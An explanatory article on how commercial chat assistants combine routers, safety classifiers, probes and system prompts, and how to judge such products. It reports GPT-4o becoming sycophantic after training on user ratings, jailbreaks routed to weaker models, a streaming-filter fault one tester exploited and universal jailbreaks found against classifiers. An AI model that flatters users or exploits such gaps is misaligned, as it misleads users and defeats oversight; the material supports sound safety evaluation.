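# Model routing and guardrail layers in commercial chat systems, and how to judge a product that is not one model

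## What is a chat product made of besides its model?

A chat assistant is a commercial service that answers messages written or spoken in ordinary language. ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) are the best known. Each usually combines several trained models with a good deal of other software, though it looks like a single program. That software includes a router, which picks the model that answers a given message, and guardrails, which check, block or alter what goes into that model and what comes out of it. Providers change these parts often, usually without changing the product's name. Anyone who tests, buys or regulates an assistant therefore has to ask which combination of parts a test or rule covers.

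### Terms

A model is one trained neural network. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Two networks with different weights are different models, even if they share a brand name. A product combines one or more models with the router, guardrails, instructions and tools around them, and customers use it under one name. People reach a product through a surface, such as the website, the phone app or the API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's own program send requests to the provider's servers. The configuration is the exact combination of model, settings, instructions and guardrails used to produce a given answer.

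Names follow these distinctions loosely. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model or product before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists four models behind the name GPT-5 in ChatGPT: a fast one, a slower "thinking" one that reasons at length before it replies, and a mini version of each. It also lists gpt-5-thinking-pro, a separate name for the thinking model when it runs with a setting that uses extra computation in parallel on each answer.

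### The path of one message

Suppose someone asks an assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Providers do not publish their full pipelines, so the steps below follow a typical order, and some may run at the same time. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) divide the route from question to answer into nine layers, several of which outsiders cannot observe.

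Before any model receives a question, the servers check the user's account for the plan and the remaining allowance. In ChatGPT in December 2026, these strongly affect which model answers. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the Free and Go plans get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, even when they select Think for a harder question. Paying users who choose GPT-6 get GPT-6 Sol at every thinking level except Pro, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. A subscriber on the $200 plan who uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro is moved automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking at its medium level. During a rollout, the menu entry "Latest" means GPT-6.2 in accounts that have the new menu and GPT-6 in accounts that do not. The provider may also have placed the account in an experimental group without telling its owner.

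Next the servers put text in front of the user's question. This text includes the system prompt, a set of instructions from the provider or developer that the user usually doesn't see. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) explains that the system prompt defines the model's guidelines and "personality" and takes precedence over what the user types. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that in Claude's apps it supplies current information, including about Anthropic's own models, and encourages habits such as discussing topics factually. Anthropic publishes the version it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but not the versions it uses when search is on. The servers may also add the user's saved preferences and earlier conversations at this point.

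One line of such a prompt can lower the quality of the work. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line telling Claude Code, its programming assistant, to keep final replies under about 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two different models, and the company removed the line four days after adding it.

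The input check comes next. It is usually a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, here allowed and not allowed. The question about cleaning products may pass, or its wording may be close enough to a request for a poison to trigger a refusal, a further check or a change of model. OpenAI warns that its checks on higher-risk biological and cybersecurity requests can occasionally affect legitimate ones.

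Neumann and Singh's *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* uses an invented case to show how one classifier's verdict can affect the rest of a system. An employee tells a company's mental health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classifier labels the combined text a crisis, and the answering model receives a crisis plan along with the message. The model responds as if to a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of stress. A test of the answering model alone would have found nothing wrong.

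If neither the plan nor the user has fixed the model, the router picks one. The router OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025 based its choice on the complexity of the conversation, among other factors. Administrators can also influence the choice. In mid-2026, OpenAI offered enterprise customers a setting that sent reasoning requests from the automatic mode to a smaller model, Thinking mini, instead of the full Thinking model. With this setting on, an employee who had chosen "Auto" would have got a weaker model for those requests and would have had no reason to choose differently.

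The answering model receives the whole bundle and writes a reply, which depends on the model's settings as well as its weights. The most important setting is reasoning effort, which is how long the model works on a problem before answering. Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code from high to medium in March 2026 and raised it again a month later, after users complained that the assistant had become less intelligent. In the same weeks, with the weights still unchanged, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had once sat idle for more than an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

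Tools add more variation. When Anthropic tested two of its models on over 600 prompts about the 2026 US midterm elections, Opus 4.7 searched the web on 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. The models answered the rest without fresh information. A tool can also be another model. Since September 2026, ChatGPT's voice mode can use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or to reason through something hard (OpenAI, 2026).

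The hardware beneath these layers can also fail in ways that look like a worse model. InfoQ (2025) reported Anthropic's account of three overlapping faults from August 2025. An error in directing requests to servers affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A misconfigured group of servers corrupted some output. A fault in the compiler, which translates a model's calculations for a particular chip, affected a smaller model for almost two weeks.

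Most assistants stream their answers, displaying words while the model is still producing them. A guardrail on the output therefore has to check unfinished text. It can let words through immediately and cut the answer off if something objectionable appears, or it can hold back a little text at a time, which makes the user wait. This step is hard to observe from outside. Wang and colleagues could strip out the apps' formatting, but they could not rule out that a filter had changed the text before it reached them.

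When a check fires, the product may refuse, show a prepared notice or fall back, which means handing the request to another model. It may also fall back when a usage limit runs out. A refusal written by the answering model can look just like one imposed by a classifier, but the source matters when the provider wants to correct an over-refusal, which is a refusal of a harmless request such as the one about cleaning products. An engineer can adjust a classifier by editing its numerical threshold, but changing the model's own habits takes more training or a new system prompt.

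Finally, the servers log the exchange, and these logs affect later answers. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 router continuously on signals such as users switching models manually. Earlier, in April 2025, it began using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), those ratings probably helped make the model sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree).

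### One name in the app and in the API

Many of these steps are absent from the API or left to the developer. By default, the API has no hidden system prompt or tools, and the developer can set the reasoning effort that the app would otherwise set. Anthropic's updates to its apps' system prompt do not apply to its API. The available models can differ too. On the day of GPT-5's release, Willison (2025), in *GPT-5*, pointed out that the name referred to a switching system in ChatGPT but to three separate models in the API, each with four levels of reasoning. All three were versions of the thinking model, and none was the fast model that answered most questions in ChatGPT.

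Companies have used the difference between the chatbot and the API as a defense. In 2024, journalists tested answers to election questions and did not find the safeguards that had been promised. Two companies replied that the journalists had used the API, according to Proof News's *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Anthropic said its safeguards would reach the chatbot first. The defense may well have been accurate, but it meant that any developer building on the API was offering voters a version without those protections.

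The gap between the chat app and the API can be very large for a particular behavior. In the tests behind *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit by Peter Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times more often in the app than through the API. With GPT-5, the difference was much smaller and in the opposite direction, with more of the harmful behaviors in the app, so testers can't correct for the gap by assuming the app is always more careful. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), which compares answers to health questions, also reports that several differences reversed direction when the underlying model changed.

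Wang and colleagues sent identical questions from standard benchmarks to seven systems through both the app and the API. Accuracy was modestly higher through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. They could not confirm that the app and API were running the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model's weights), so part of the gap may come from different models rather than the layers around one model.

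An API name doesn't always refer to a fixed model either. Some names include a date, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, while others are aliases that the provider can switch to a new model. Google offers aliases for its Gemini models that, according to documentation quoted in *Silent Updates* (2026), move to the newest stable version as soon as one is available. A developer who tests with such an alias in spring may be using a different model by autumn without having changed any code.

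### Why providers build this way

Cost is the plainest reason to use more than one model. At launch, API customers paid $10 per million output tokens (words or pieces of words) for GPT-5, $2 for GPT-5 Mini and 40 cents for GPT-5 Nano. Prices are only a rough guide to what a provider spends, but with more than 900 million people using ChatGPT every week, sending easy questions to a small model must save a great deal. A cascade saves money in the same way in any chain of components, by having a cheap one handle everything first and pass only some cases to a more expensive one.

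Speed is another reason for a provider to lower a model's effort. Anthropic lowered the default effort setting in Claude Code because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen, and medium effort had given only slightly weaker results in internal tests, with much less waiting. Users turned out to prefer the longer wait, which shows that a provider can misjudge what people value when it sets such a default.

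Separate components also let a provider manage risk without training a new model for each group of customers. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities, for verified organizations only.

A company can change a system prompt much faster than it can train a corrected model. OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025, and by Sunday it knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which softened the behavior as a stopgap, and on Monday it began to restore the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI writes that system prompts are easy to modify but affect output less than further training does, and it trained GPT-5 specifically against sycophancy. It is also easy to introduce mistakes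 by changing a prompt, and testing may not catch them. The harmful line in Claude Code was released after several weeks of internal testing.

### Compound AI systems

Zaharia and colleagues wrote about this general idea in 2024 under the name "compound AI systems," on the blog of Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, a university laboratory. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, defines them as systems that carry out AI tasks with several interacting components. The early interest was in performance. Another survey, *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), gives their purpose as handling complex tasks that a language model cannot handle alone. That describes a search tool well enough, but it fits badly with a guardrail, which exists to make the system do less, and it hardly fits a fallback to a cheaper model.

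One technical point from that literature does apply here. Engineers can train a neural network as a whole because they can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error, but they can't do that calculation across a chain that includes a search engine or a fixed rule. They often tune the parts of such a chain separately, and some faults appear only when the parts run together. Neumann and Singh compare such a system to a blended soup, in which a diner can taste that something is off but can't pick out the ingredient. Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code in spring 2026. Three unrelated changes, each affecting different users on different dates, together looked like a vague general decline, which the company's own evaluations did not at first reproduce.

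Published test results seldom include enough detail to identify which configuration was tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examines the public documentation of 13 providers and finds none that lets an outsider fully connect a published safety evaluation to the system now answering users. If a company announces that its assistant scores 90% on an exam, the score may come from a model run through the API at high effort with no tools, while most customers use a smaller model with a long system prompt and web search. If the company says the assistant is safe, the safety may come from the model's training or from a classifier that the API leaves out. To judge either claim, a reader needs to know which configuration it describes and how far it holds for the others sold under the same name.

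## How does a router decide which model answers?

A router usually has to choose before any model has answered the message, so it must estimate how well each one would do. The main ways to set up the choice are to write fixed rules, train a predictor to estimate which model will do well, or let a cheap model try first and check its answer. A product can combine all three, and OpenAI has changed the mix in ChatGPT several times since August 2025.

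### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a line of ordinary program code, such as "if the account is on the free plan, use the small model." ChatGPT switches models this way when a user reaches a usage limit. Rules take almost no computation to run, and an engineer can read them and know in advance what they will do. But a rule based only on the user's plan sends a request for a synonym and a request to check a proof to the same model.

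Rules can also go by subject, sending programming questions to one model and mathematics to another, and this works surprisingly well. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared trained routers with a simple reference that used, for each set of test questions, whichever model had scored best on that set. The best trained routers scored close to this reference. The reference models were chosen after their scores were known, but the result suggests that much of what trained routers learn is to recognize the subject.

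### A trained predictor with a threshold

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, describe the usual trained router as a predictor followed by a selector. First an encoder, itself a small language model, turns the message into a list of several hundred numbers, arranged so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. From that list the predictor estimates, for each available model, the probability that it would answer correctly. The selector then weighs those probabilities against cost. Lu and colleagues use this score, and the model with the highest score gets the message:

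score = (1 − λ) × probability of a correct answer − λ × cost

The provider sets λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. At 0 the router ignores cost, and at 1 it always takes the cheapest model. When there are only two models, a little algebra turns the score into a threshold. The router should use the strong model when

P(strong is correct) − P(cheap is correct) > λ/(1 − λ) × (cost of strong − cost of cheap)

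The left side is the predicted gain from using the strong model, and the right side is the threshold the gain must exceed. Suppose a provider scales its costs so that the strong model costs 1 and the cheap one 0.1, and sets λ to 0.2. The threshold is then 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225. If the predictor gives the strong model a 90% chance of success on a question and the cheap model 60%, the gain is 0.30, so the strong model answers. If the chances are 95% and 85%, the gain is 0.10, so the cheap model answers.

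The gain from using the strong model is easy to confuse with the difficulty of the question. A question that neither model can answer is very difficult, but sending it to the strong model only adds expense. A router that sends every hard-looking question to the strong model wastes money on those cases.

To train the predictor, researchers put the same questions to every model and record which models answer each one correctly. Lu and colleagues assembled 302,371 training questions for nine models, with 2.8 million of these correctness labels across the whole collection. The simplest method, k-nearest neighbors, only stores these records during training. For a new question, it finds the most similar stored questions and counts how many each model answered correctly. RouteLLM, an early two-model router from 2024, instead learned from preference data, which consists of judgments about which of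 two answers was better.

A company running a live product has a harder time collecting such data. Most of its users' questions have no answer key, and usually only one model replies to each message, so the company can seldom tell from its logs whether the other model would have done better. Preference data can partly make up for this, but it has side effects. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes a router safety benchmark by Kassem and colleagues, who found that routers trained on preferences can go by a request's category and so send jailbreaks (inputs designed to get help that a system is meant to withhold) to weaker, less safe models. A sender can also word a message to push a router toward a model of their choice.

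### A cascade

In a cascade, a cheap model answers first, and a scoring component, often another small model, rates the answer. If the rating reaches a threshold, the product uses the answer. Otherwise, a more expensive model answers the question from scratch. FrugalGPT (2023) is the best-known early example and calls models in order from small to large.

A cascade can catch problems that the question alone would not reveal, because its scorer judges an actual answer. But when the scorer rejects that answer, the provider still pays for it, and the user waits for both models. The app also can't stream the cheaper model's answer until the scorer has finished, unless it risks showing an answer and then replacing it. Cascades therefore probably suit background work better than live conversation.

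### A worked example

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 unit per question and answers 70% correctly, while a strong model costs 10 units and answers 90% correctly, including every question the cheap model gets right. Out of 100 questions, both models get 70 right, only the strong model gets another 20 right, and both get the remaining 10 wrong.

Suppose a router sends a random 30 of every 100 questions to the strong model. The strong model answers 90% of those correctly and the cheap model answers 70% of the rest correctly, for a total of 27 + 49 = 76 correct answers. The average cost per question is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7. If the router instead sends exactly the 30 questions that the cheap model would fail, the cost is still 3.7 but accuracy rises to 90%, the same as using the strong model for everything.

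| Method | Share sent to the strong model | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 0% | 70% | 1.0 |
| Strong model only | 100% | 90% | 10.0 |
| Random choice | 30% | 76% | 3.7 |
| Every question the cheap model would fail | 30% | 90% | 3.7 |
| Only questions the strong model would rescue | 20% | 90% | 2.8 |
| Cascade with a perfect check | 30% | 90% | 4.0 |

The fifth row shows the gain rule applied perfectly. The 10 hopeless questions stay with the cheap model, which lowers the cost to 2.8. The cascade costs 4.0 because every question goes to the cheap model first, and 30 of them then go to the strong model as well.

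Real routers perform somewhere between random and perfect routing. Suppose the cheap model would have failed half of the 30 questions sent to the strong model. If the strong model answers two thirds of those 15 correctly, the same share as for the cheap model's failures overall, accuracy is 80%. That is four points higher than with random routing, and the provider pays the same 3.7.

No router in this example can beat 90%, because the cheap model never succeeds where the strong one fails. With real models, the cheap one sometimes does, so a good router can in principle be more accurate than any single model it uses.

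### How well routers do

Li and colleagues tested this with 13 leading models of 2025 on ten sets of questions. GPT-5 had the best average accuracy, but much cheaper models matched the best commercial ones on some mathematics and question-answering sets. The best routers improved on GPT-5's average accuracy by up to 4% in relative terms, or matched it while cutting the cost by up to 31.7%. The perfect routers in the example cut it by 63% or more. The published figures come from each method's most favorable setting, so a company that had to choose the setting in advance might save less.

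Several routers did worse than using GPT-5 for everything. FrugalGPT and HybridLLM, a two-model router that predicts how difficult a question is, had trouble saving money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives developers access to many companies' models, offers an automatic router that scored 24.7% below GPT-5. It chose from a different, much larger list of models, so its lower score could be due to poor choices, a weaker list, or both.

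The newer methods hardly differ in performance. Lu and colleagues compared 21 of them on five benchmarks and found that the top five were on average only 0.22 percentage points apart. K-nearest neighbors was among the top methods on every benchmark. Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle, an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will be right. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports similar results, with the best routers a few points above the best single model and the oracle roughly twenty points above the best routers.

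An oracle's accuracy is slightly overstated, since one of nine models may get the right answer by luck. To check, Lu and colleagues sampled each model's answer ten times and counted the model as correct only if most of its answers were. On their own benchmark, the oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, and about 93% of the gap between it and the routers remained. So most of the gap comes from routers failing to choose a model that usually gets the question right.

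Routers fail mainly on questions that only a few models can answer. Such questions made up between 8.5% and 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the performance gap. Routers tended to send them to the model with the best overall record, much as they did with other questions. Two leading routers could choose different models on up to 70% of questions and still score nearly the same, because each outperformed the other on about the same number of those questions.

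Eight routers gained only 1.24 points on average from over ten times as much training data, a larger encoder and further training of the encoder itself. Lu and colleagues conclude that a router may need to see part of a model's attempt before it can choose much better. A cascade already does that, but FrugalGPT's results suggest that it's hard to build a scorer good enough to benefit from it.

A chat product differs from these tests in ways that could make routing easier or harder. Choosing between two models is simpler than choosing among thirteen, but real conversations run over many turns and often have no single correct answer. Response time also matters, though most research ignores it. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, two models had similar accuracy and cost, but one took about 32 seconds to respond and the other 262. Li and colleagues knew of no routing method designed to balance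 accuracy, cost and speed.

### The GPT-5 router

Until August 2025, ChatGPT's paying users picked models such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini from a menu. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) announced a single default to replace them. Within that default, a router chose between the fast model, gpt-5-main, and gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI described as the successors to GPT-4o and o3 respectively. Many subscribers had been making that kind of choice by hand, and they could still select the thinking model themselves.

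OpenAI said the router chose a model based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the request, whether the answer would need tools and what the user explicitly asked for. For example, a user could bring in the thinking model by typing "think hard about this". OpenAI's description leaves out how the router weighed these signals, where its threshold lay and how often it chose badly.

OpenAI kept training the router on data from use, including when people switched models themselves, how often they preferred one response to another, and measured correctness. Correctness is the closest to the labels that researchers use, but it can be measured only when someone can check the answer. A manual switch is ambiguous because the answer may have been poor or just slow. Training on preferences favors answers that people like, and OpenAI had learned with GPT-4o months earlier that people can like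 answers that aren't good.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X on August 8 that the router, which he called the "autoswitcher", had been out of action for part of the previous day, its first, and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. He also said that OpenAI was adjusting the decision boundary, which separates requests for one model from requests for the other, so that people would get the right model more often. Many users could have formed a poor first impression of GPT-5 even if the models themselves were working perfectly.

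Within days OpenAI gave users more control. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported that people could leave the choice to the router or make it themselves, and that GPT-4o was back. Altman expected most users to want Auto, and the usage limits gave subscribers a reason to stay with it. According to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models*, Plus subscribers could send up to 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5 Thinking if they selected it by hand, but messages that the router sent there did not count toward the cap, so the router could keep using the model after a subscriber had reached the cap.

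Under a separate rule, once a user reached the general usage limits, a mini version of each model handled the remaining messages. This could make a large difference to the answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking without web access answered 55% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. The mini model also gave fewer wrong answers, 26% against 40%, because it declined to answer more often. With web search on, as it was by default in ChatGPT, the gap may well have been smaller.

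The router's choice affected safety as well. In OpenAI's test with known jailbreaks attached to requests about nonviolent crime, gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe output 99.5% of the time and gpt-5-main 93.4%. Someone who sent such a request could get either model under the same product name.

### Why OpenAI withdrew it

Automatic routing greatly increased the use of reasoning models. According to figures Altman gave shortly after the launch, cited by The Decoder, the share using them rose from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. This met the company's goal of showing more people its best work, but it was expensive because reasoning models do more computation for each answer.

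On December 11, 2025, with the release of GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed automatic switching for reasoning from the Free and Go plans. Users on those plans now got the fast model by default and had to select Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the reason as maximizing choice, and the company told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder pointed to the cost of the expensive models and to OpenAI's interest in daily active users. These explanations can all be true, since people who dislike waiting will use a slow product less, and sending their questions to a cheap model pleases them while saving money. However, maximizing choice is a slightly odd reason for the change, because free users lost the option of automatic switching.

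Paying users kept the router for another nine months, though it became less prominent. GPT-5.1 Auto was still routing each question in November 2025. In March 2026, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI moved the function into a Configure menu under the name "Auto-switch to Thinking."

Meanwhile, OpenAI was moving the decision about how much to reason into the models. GPT-5.1 Instant, the fast model released in November 2025, could reason a little on harder questions, and GPT-5.1 Thinking adjusted how long it worked to the task. Such models need less help from a router, but extra thinking still takes time and costs money, so it is worthwhile only when the expected improvement is large enough.

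When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it said it planned to merge the fast and thinking abilities into a single model "in the near future." For Plus and Pro subscribers, that took a year. In *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), published on August 6, OpenAI announced that one model now produced both instant answers and deeper reasoning for these subscribers, with a slider to set how much thought went into each answer. OpenAI wanted higher effort to feel like the same model taking more time, without the change of tone that came with switching models. Free users got a similar arrangement with a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a Think button.

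The merger was partial. The highest setting, Pro, still runs on a different model, and the small models for free users remain separate from those for subscribers. But the merger removed much of the reason for routing between fast and slow answers. On September 14, 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro users worldwide, though it kept automatic switching for safety.

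### What ChatGPT does now

In December 2026, ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers use a slider to set how much the model thinks, within the limits of their plan. Instant doesn't move up to a higher thinking level when a request is complex. In August 2025, a phrase such as "think harder" or "think deeply" was one of the router's four signals, but OpenAI says these phrases no longer trigger a switch.

Business customers have kept more of the old behavior. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, ChatGPT can still add reasoning automatically when Instant is selected, and a setting called Higher intelligence controls this. The extra reasoning may count toward the customer's reasoning allowance, whereas the GPT-5 router's switches in 2025 did not count toward the Thinking cap.

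The consumer plans no longer use the trained router, but they still use fixed rules about plans and usage limits. Some of the models that take over at a limit have never appeared in the model picker. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant Mini for people who had reached their limit on GPT-5.3 Instant, and left it out of the picker because it served only as a fallback. OpenAI has also dropped some of these rules. Since September 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers who reach a voice limit no longer switch to a mini voice model.

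It can be hard to establish even which model each plan currently uses. OpenAI's October 7 release note lists GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users, but its help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna in early December. The difference could be due to a slow rollout or an out-of-date page.

### Other assistants

Google has relied on users to choose from a menu in its Gemini app, which in December 2025 offered Fast, Thinking and Pro. When OpenAI simplified ChatGPT's menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro in 2026, TechRadar compared it to Gemini's. Unlike Gemini, ChatGPT at the time also had a switch, on by default, that let it choose based on the complexity of the question.

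Microsoft added GPT-5 to Copilot on the day the model launched in August 2025. It also introduced a Smart mode, in which Copilot decided whether a request needed a quick reply or longer reasoning. Users could leave the choice of model to Copilot, as OpenAI had intended for ChatGPT.

HuggingChat Omni, from the AI company Hugging Face, selects among openly available models from many developers, whereas the GPT-5 router chose among models that OpenAI had trained to work together. Tone and safety training are likely to differ more among HuggingChat Omni's models. Li and colleagues, who name both products as examples of real-time routing, found that adding more models to a pool brings diminishing returns and that a small, well-chosen set can beat a larger random one, so a long list of models is a weak reason to expect better answers.

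In all of these products, the router trades off quality against cost or waiting time. A product can also switch models for unrelated reasons, as when a guardrail in Claude Fable sends a request to another model.

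## How do guardrail layers work, and how often do they err?

A guardrail screens requests or answers, and it can err in two ways. It can flag a harmless one (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a miss). Most guardrails compute a score and compare it with a threshold. A provider that lowers the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. Reducing both errors at once takes a better guardrail, or several that fail on different requests.

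### Rules and keyword filters

The simplest guardrail is a list of forbidden words or patterns. Like a router's fixed rules, it takes little computing power and is easy to inspect, but it can't account for meaning. A rule against "chlorine gas" would block a parent asking whether two cleaning products have just produced chlorine gas, and would miss a harmful request that avoided the phrase.

A slightly more advanced filter learns from examples which words tend to appear in attacks. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested several such classifiers, which run on ordinary processors. On attacks similar to the training examples, the best classifier came within one percentage point of a neural network with two billion weights, at about a fifth of the cost. The classifiers did much worse on unfamiliar attacks.

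### Classifiers on the input and output

An input classifier checks the request before the answering model begins. It is often a language model fine-tuned to classify requests, so it can recognize a paraphrase or a request in another language. But it can't take the answer into account, and an alarming question often has a harmless answer.

An output classifier checks the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic for streamed answers. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes the threshold, the servers stop the answer. The researchers labeled complete answers as harmful or harmless, then trained the classifier to predict the label from every partial version of the answer, from the first token onward.

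Stopping an answer midway can't take back what the user has already read, and it depends on the surrounding software. During testing, a fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. One tester's apparent success against the classifiers came from this fault.

Some answers look harmless until they are read with the question that prompted them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation before it.

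### Probes

As a model processes each token, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which the servers normally discard. A probe reuses them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are activations, the w's and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Since the answering model has already computed the activations, this adds very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues put the addition at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights would need about 8 billion.

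A single odd token can raise a probe's score, so the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens during training. They also made training concentrate on the points where the probe was most confident of harm, because many harmful conversations start innocently and ordinary training would have penalized the probe for scoring the innocent part as harmless.

On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier attacks, the finished probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests. A probe also has to be fitted to a specific model, and using it requires access to that model's activations.

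### Instructions in the system prompt

A provider can also use the system prompt to tell the model what to decline. Before releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic added an instruction not to give drug doses or combinations, even when a user presents the request as a way to reduce harm. Such an instruction works only if the model follows it, so a jailbreak that overcomes the model's safety training may overcome the instruction too.

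Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports how a system prompt changed Fable 5's responses in tests in seven languages. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of harmful requests through the API without a system prompt, and to 98.51% with a near-final version of the Claude app's prompt, so the prompt roughly halved the harmful responses. It also raised refusals of harmless requests about fiftyfold, from 0.01% to 0.49%, which is still fewer than one in 200. Those harmless requests were all on sensitive subjects, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

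### What can follow a flag

The provider decides what happens after a flag. The product can refuse or fall back to another model, as Fable 5 does in Claude's apps, or it can alter the answer. The *System Card* for Fable 5 originally described measures that would, without telling the user, make Claude less effective at helping to build frontier models. Anthropic switched to a visible fallback two days after publishing it.

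Other consequences come later or affect the account. In May 2025, Anthropic described using more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreak attempts. These can be slower because no user is waiting for them. A provider may warn a customer or close the account after repeated flags. It may also exempt a customer with a legitimate need from some of the classifiers.

The harm from a false positive depends on which of these follows. An unnecessary second check adds a fraction of a second, whereas an unnecessary suspension can make a customer lose their work. Even a plain refusal can disrupt more than the blocked request. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports that in Claude Code, a blocked request came back as an error that could halt a larger job shared among several agents.

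### From Constitutional Classifiers to two stages

Anthropic's current guardrails grew out of the constitutional classifiers that Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025. The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of permitted and restricted content. For example, it permits explaining the properties of household chemicals but not helping someone acquire restricted ones. A language model uses the list to write thousands of training examples of requests and answers, and other programs translate and paraphrase them or add known jailbreaks. To change what the classifiers block, engineers edit the list and retrain them on new examples.

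The researchers invited 405 people to try to make a prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use.

An improved version, closer to a usable product, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, turned up one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field.

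Cunningham and colleagues then tried to make the system harder to bypass while using less compute. The exchange classifier was more robust than the separate classifiers but used 50% more compute. To reduce compute, they put a smaller classifier in front of it as a cascade, and later replaced the smaller classifier with a probe.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
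|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In the final design, the probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict combines both scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. Anthropic ran this system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or 500 requests in a million.

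The saving in compute is large and well documented, but the improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, but the older design as rebuilt for the new comparison refused only 0.073%. Against that rate, the drop is about a third, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The robustness figure for the final design rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts, and one vulnerability is too few to show that this design beats the intermediate ones. Experts working outside the bounty also found universal jailbreaks against the version with two classifiers, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

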